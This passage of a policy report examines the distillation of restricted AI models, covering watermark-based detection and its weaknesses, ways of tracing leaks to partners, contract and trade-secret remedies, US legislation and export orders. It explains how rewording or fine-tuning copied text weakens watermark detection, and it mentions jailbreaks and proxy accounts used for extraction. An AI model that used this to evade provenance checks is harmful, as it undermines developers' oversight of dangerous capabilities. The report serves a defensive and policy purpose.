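|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, weights available | Chang and colleagues: 100% detected after mild rewording, 55% after moderate | Sander and colleagues: p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | Sander and colleagues: p rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Watermark, queries only (Chang and colleagues) | 90% detected after mild rewording, 5% after moderate | No better than chance with 10% marked or less | Fine-tuning on other reasoning cut detection to about chance; reinforcement learning did not |
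| Agreement with shadow models (Chen and Du) | Scores fell, but the test still flagged every suspect | Untested | Untested |
| Comparison of weights | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Still effective after extensive fine-tuning |

Paraphrasing is the most serious problem, because the copier loses so little by it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, student models trained on reworded text scored above 77% on school mathematics, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original text. Having another model expand summaries into full traces would probably remove most of the watermark as a side effect. The copier would have to avoid using Claude for this, since its rewording would carry a new watermark.

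The result for reinforcement learning is encouraging because serious copiers are likely to use it after distillation. But those runs moved the students' weights at most about a twentieth as far as the fine-tuning did, so a large company's much longer training might weaken the signal more.

### Which partner supplied the text?

Claude's watermark identifies Claude, but Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key contains anything that would identify a user or an organisation. To trace a copy to a partner, the developer therefore needs something that differs between partners.

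The developer may be able to use stored answers to identify which partner's records were copied. If a suspect predicts the text sent to one security firm much better than similar text sent to the others, that firm's records are the likely source. This can work even if the suspect was trained on only some of the text being checked. With access to the suspect's weights and 5% of its training data watermarked, Sander and colleagues got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when only 10% of the text they checked had been in that data. However, a watermark shared by all partners would produce some signal on every partner's text, so the developer would have to compare the strength of the signals. The developer must also have kept the text, which a 30-day retention limit or a zero-retention agreement may prevent.

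The developer could instead give each partner its own watermark key, or plant harmless details in the answers each partner receives, such as unusual but correct variable names. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a related method, which puts watermarked text into a public test set and checks whether models have trained on it. Separate keys would let the developer identify partners from their text, so it would have to tell them that Anthropic's current assurance no longer applied. Two partners who compared answers might also find the planted details and remove them.

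The closest experiment to a partner-specific marker covers students that learn only from a teacher's scores, where there is no text to watermark. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had the teacher use a secret list of preferences between equally acceptable approaches to certain problems, such as one graph algorithm over another. The teacher raised or lowered the scores of good answers by 5% of the scale to match the list. Over many rounds of training, the student adopted the preferences. A calibrated test detected all eight marked models, and none of 40 unrelated models exceeded its threshold.

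A developer could give each partner a different list, but Li and colleagues used only four two-way preferences, which allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A programme with 200 partners would need at least eight preferences, and more to allow for errors. Honest partners would also receive slightly biased scores.

Testing many partners creates a further risk of false accusation. If the developer checked 200 partner keys at a 1% threshold, it should expect two false matches. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, each key would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less. If the suspect model's text had one percentage point more green tokens than expected, the developer would then need about 50,000 tokens of text by Xu and colleagues' formula, up from about 23,000. Chang and colleagues' ranking test would need 19,999 decoys, which would take about 9,000 hours on a single graphics processor at the speed they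 report.

A match would still identify only whose answers the suspect model had learned from. The developer would need the partner's own logs to find out who had taken them.

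## What do contracts, law and government policy add?

A developer that catches a partner copying its model can close the account, demand records and sue an organisation whose name and address it knows. It has fewer remedies against a company that uses false accounts. US law doesn't forbid distillation in itself, and government action in 2026 has focused mainly on foreign companies, so the contract is the main legal protection against a dishonest partner.

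### What a developer can enforce against a partner

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. The word "competing" leaves a gap. A bank that trained a small model on Mythos's answers and used it only to scan its own code could argue that it was not competing with anyone, but a thief could steal that model and use it to attack others. The developer could close the gap by forbidding partners to train any model on the answers without written permission. The individual contracts for Glasswing and Daybreak are not public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has done this.

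Termination is the quickest remedy because the developer doesn't need a court. It stops new requests but leaves the partner with everything it has saved. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed in June, limits this remedy for some government customers. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, vendors may not disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government agrees first. A developer that suspected a leak from a military customer might have to ask permission before closing the account.

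An audit clause would let the developer, or an inspector both sides trust, examine the partner's training records and stored transcripts, which the developer's logs don't cover. Partners have good reason to resist, because the systems that hold these records may also hold their clients' secrets. They might more readily accept an inspector who sees only which models they have trained and on what data. It is not public whether current partner contracts include audit rights.

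Damages would be hard to win because they compensate for a loss, and the developer would have to show what it had lost through a copy that nobody has sold. The price of the answers is a poor measure of that loss, since 10,000 transcripts cost about $8,000 at list price and the partner has already paid for them. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant as punishment rather than as an estimate of the loss. If the student model can write exploits, an injunction ordering the partner to delete it may be more useful than damages, provided nobody else has a copy.

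A contract binds only those who sign it. A partner's employee who sells a folder of transcripts may have no contract with the developer, and the buyer has none. If the partner's contract required it to protect the transcripts, the developer could sue the partner for failing to do so, but it would need other laws to act against the employee or the buyer.

Whoever runs a false account has also accepted the terms of service, but under an invented name. The developer can ban the account immediately but can't win damages until it identifies the real company, and a Chinese company may have no US assets for a court to seize. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, suggest suing the proxy resellers instead. Some may be within a court's reach, and their business depends on low legal risk.

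### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright gives developers little protection, because US law protects work by human authors and a model's answers generally have no human author. War on the Rocks therefore calls "intellectual property theft" a legally dubious description of distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that copyright might protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. Distillation also doesn't, by itself, use a patented method.

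Trade secret law is more promising. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out. A person breaks the law by acquiring it through improper means, which include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act allows reverse engineering, such as buying a product and studying how it works, and an ordinary customer who learns from a model's answers can argue that they did the same.

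Sokhansanj doubts that distilling a public model would count as trade secret theft, since anyone with an account can get the answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes to proceed. The quotes were online, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough of the company's database to compete with it. That case also involved allegations that software code was copied, which does not happen in distillation. A more recent suit raised a trade secret claim over jailbreaking, but it settled before the court ruled on the merits.

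Partner access makes it easier for the developer to argue that the model's answers are secret. The public cannot buy the answers that a restricted model gives to cyber partners, and the developer can point to its vetting, user lists and network restrictions as reasonable measures to protect them. A company can share a secret with 200 others and it still counts as secret, as long as each has promised to keep it. The contract should therefore require partners to keep the model's answers confidential, as well as their login details. A ban on training is not enough, because a partner can break it without revealing anything.

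A partner would have defences. Once it publishes a patch or a security report, the contents are no longer secret. If the contract gives the partner ownership of the model's answers, the developer will struggle to claim them as its secrets. The more people Anthropic admits to the lower tiers of its cyber programme, the easier it becomes to argue that ordinary Mythos answers are just another commercial product.

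A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning now looks considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers, whether the copier is a partner or a stranger. In July Sokhansanj accepted that non-public reasoning or token probabilities would change the analysis, but saw no evidence that distillers were getting them. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both reported operators obtaining hidden reasoning.

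The same uncertainty affects sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which depend on a finding of trade secret theft. The government first used that law in February 2026. Wildeford and Bearman would apply it to distillers and the resellers who supply them, while Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) prefers powers that don't depend on whether a model's outputs are trade secrets.

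### When copying counts as unauthorised access

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is weakest against people the developer has vetted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that liability depends on whether a person was allowed to reach the information, not why they wanted it. A partner that is allowed to ask Mythos for exploits still has permitted access when it asks for the improper purpose of training a model. An employee who copies transcripts from a folder they are allowed to open is in much the same position.

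Someone who bypasses a barrier is easier to prosecute. Sokhansanj describes *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records. A thief who uses a partner's API key does something similar. The contractors who used a key meant for other work to reach Mythos Preview in April may also have entered a part of the system that was closed to them. The best evidence against operators of false accounts would be that they returned under new names after the developer had cut them off.

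No court has ruled on most of these situations, so the table gives only the likely position.

| Who copies | Contract | Trade secret law | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner company, from its own records | Strong if it bars all training | Possible if the answers are confidential | Weak |
| Partner's employee, from stored transcripts | Usually reaches only the employer | Stronger, because the employee breaks a duty of secrecy | Weak if the employee could open the files |
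| Thief with a partner's key | None with the thief | Strong if the answers are secret | Strong |
| Company with false accounts on a public model | Hard to enforce | Weak for ordinary answers, stronger for hidden reasoning | Possible if it evaded a ban |

Few of these doubts apply to the theft of weights or internal design files. For instance, a judge threw out former Google engineer Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026, but his seven trade secret convictions stood.

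### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

On April 23, 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Its main allegation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, is that foreign entities, mostly based in China, use proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum commits the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. On penalties, it promises only to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

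Sharing information could also help with partners, since a company expelled from one developer's programme might apply to another's. Developers have been cautious about sharing because they compete with one another and worry about antitrust law. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they told companies that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing.

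The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would go further by defining "model extraction attack" in federal law. In the version introduced on April 15, the term means unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the person making the requests gets round access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, their concentration on particular abilities, or their timing relative to another model's development. Training that the model's owner has authorised doesn't count.

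A partner that secretly trained on its own records would fit the definition, because it would have broken the terms. But the bill's penalties apply only to foreign persons and entities, so an American partner could never qualify as an "entity of concern". A security firm in Germany that did this would qualify, even though Germany is not on the bill's list of hostile countries.

Enforcement would start with an assessment led by the State Department, due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The department would publish the names of attackers, a committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on trade restrictions, and the President could freeze the attackers' property in the United States. The bill as introduced appears to limit the vote to attacks made after the assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 might not trigger it, though they could still lead to frozen property.

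The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of an attack depends too heavily on companies' terms of service. A company could decide for itself what counts by writing broad terms. Limiting the definition to false credentials and evasion would fix that, but it would also remove the terms-of-service part, which is the only part likely to cover a partner.

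The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283 on April 22. In June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wanted Congress to include the bill in the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the final package seemed likely to contain three other measures, on chips and chipmaking equipment. If H.R. 8283 doesn't become law before a new Congress takes office on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

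Two later proposals are less advanced. Under a bipartisan bill announced in October, NIST, the federal standards agency, would write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

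### The threat of the Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. The department can add a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder to sell the company advanced chips but would not stop anyone from sending requests through a false account.

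The government has mostly threatened to use this power against distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation became intellectual property theft.

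The Commerce Department did blacklist a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba in November, but its stated reason was the risk that the unit would divert advanced chips, which Alibaba denies doing (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba has promised to fight the listing. In late October, a federal judge's initial ruling blocked some of the restrictions Alibaba faced under a separate Pentagon blacklist (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

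Zhipu's history is a reason to doubt how much listing a company deters it. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, according to Anthropic, Zhipu was collecting Claude's answers through hundreds of fake accounts. A company already cut off from American chips has little more to lose from the same penalty.

### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

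The US government's most drastic action on restricted models in 2026 restricted the developer and its customers. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

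As far as Anthropic could tell, the stated concern was a jailbreak, not distillation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a product over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

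*Mythos stories* (Masnick and Gellis, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak and that the company alerted the government. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is also a Glasswing partner. Amazon's report, which concerned the public version, led to every other partner losing access.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to a limited group (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). In a letter dated June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to give foreign nationals in the United States access to them (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The Washington Examiner's *US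 lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to additional safeguards, while Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

The lasting consequence for partners is that the government has treated the use of a model over an interface as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could keep some foreign staff away from a restricted model, but they would not restrict an American employee or secure transcripts that a partner had stored before an order arrived.

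### Would penalties change the incentive?

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the copies much worse, and that governments might need broader tools. A simple calculation shows why this could be true of the public campaigns. Let V be the value of the copy to whoever makes it, C the cost of making it, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. Copying pays if

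V − C − p·L > 0

Technical defences raise C or lower V, while legal penalties raise L. The figures below are invented.

| Copier | V | C | p | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company with false accounts | $100m | $5m | 90% | $1m | $94.1m |
| The same company, at ten times the cost | $100m | $50m | 90% | $1m | $49.1m |
| Partner company | $20m | $5m | 5% | $500m | −$10m |
| Partner's employee | $100,000 | $0 | 3% | $2m | $40,000 |

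The foreign company is almost always caught, but it continues because it loses only some of its accounts. It would still make a large profit if its costs rose tenfold.

RAND's argument is weaker for a partner company, which has far more to lose. In this example, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter the partner, but below 3% copying would be profitable. A watermark or an audit that raised the chance of detection could therefore change the partner's decision without any new law, even if it made copying no more expensive.

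An employee bears little of the company's loss, so in the example, selling transcripts would be worthwhile for them unless the chance of detection exceeded 5%. Prosecution raises the employee's personal loss, but only the partner's own security is likely to raise the chance of detection much.

Delay also limits what penalties can do. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. The assessment in H.R. 8283 alone could take six months. By the time the government named a company that had copied a restricted model, anyone might be able to download an equally capable one.

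### China's defence and the charge of hypocrisy

When US officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, The Straits Times reports. The regulators have a point that distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The White House also considers legitimate distillation vital to producing open models.

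This defence doesn't cover false identities or stolen keys. Chinese developers seem unsure how ordinary use of foreign models differs from organised collection of training data. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the developers had asked Beijing's industry regulator how to distinguish the two.

Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because these companies trained their own models on text scraped from the web, often without permission and perhaps in breach of websites' terms. Musk accused Anthropic of "stealing training data at massive scale". Sokhansanj concludes that if developers may learn from everyone else while the law stops others from learning from their models, a few companies will gain still more power.

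Just Security replies that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own security interest regardless of how those developers obtained their data. This reply justifies action against fraud and against military use of copied abilities, but not giving developers a general property right in their models' text. Toner (2026) warned a Senate committee in April that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive, and favoured steps that also protect against hacking and insider theft.

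A partner has less reason to complain about a ban on training than a website has to complain about being scraped, because the partner agreed to the terms before it received any answers. The ban is meant to protect Anthropic's market and to keep exploit-writing away from criminals. A partner can fairly ask why Anthropic should protect its market in this way after learning from other people's text, but that objection doesn't apply to the second purpose. A developer could respond by letting partners train on harmless answers and restricting only the dangerous ones, but the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that a student model could still pick up dangerous skills from the permitted answers.
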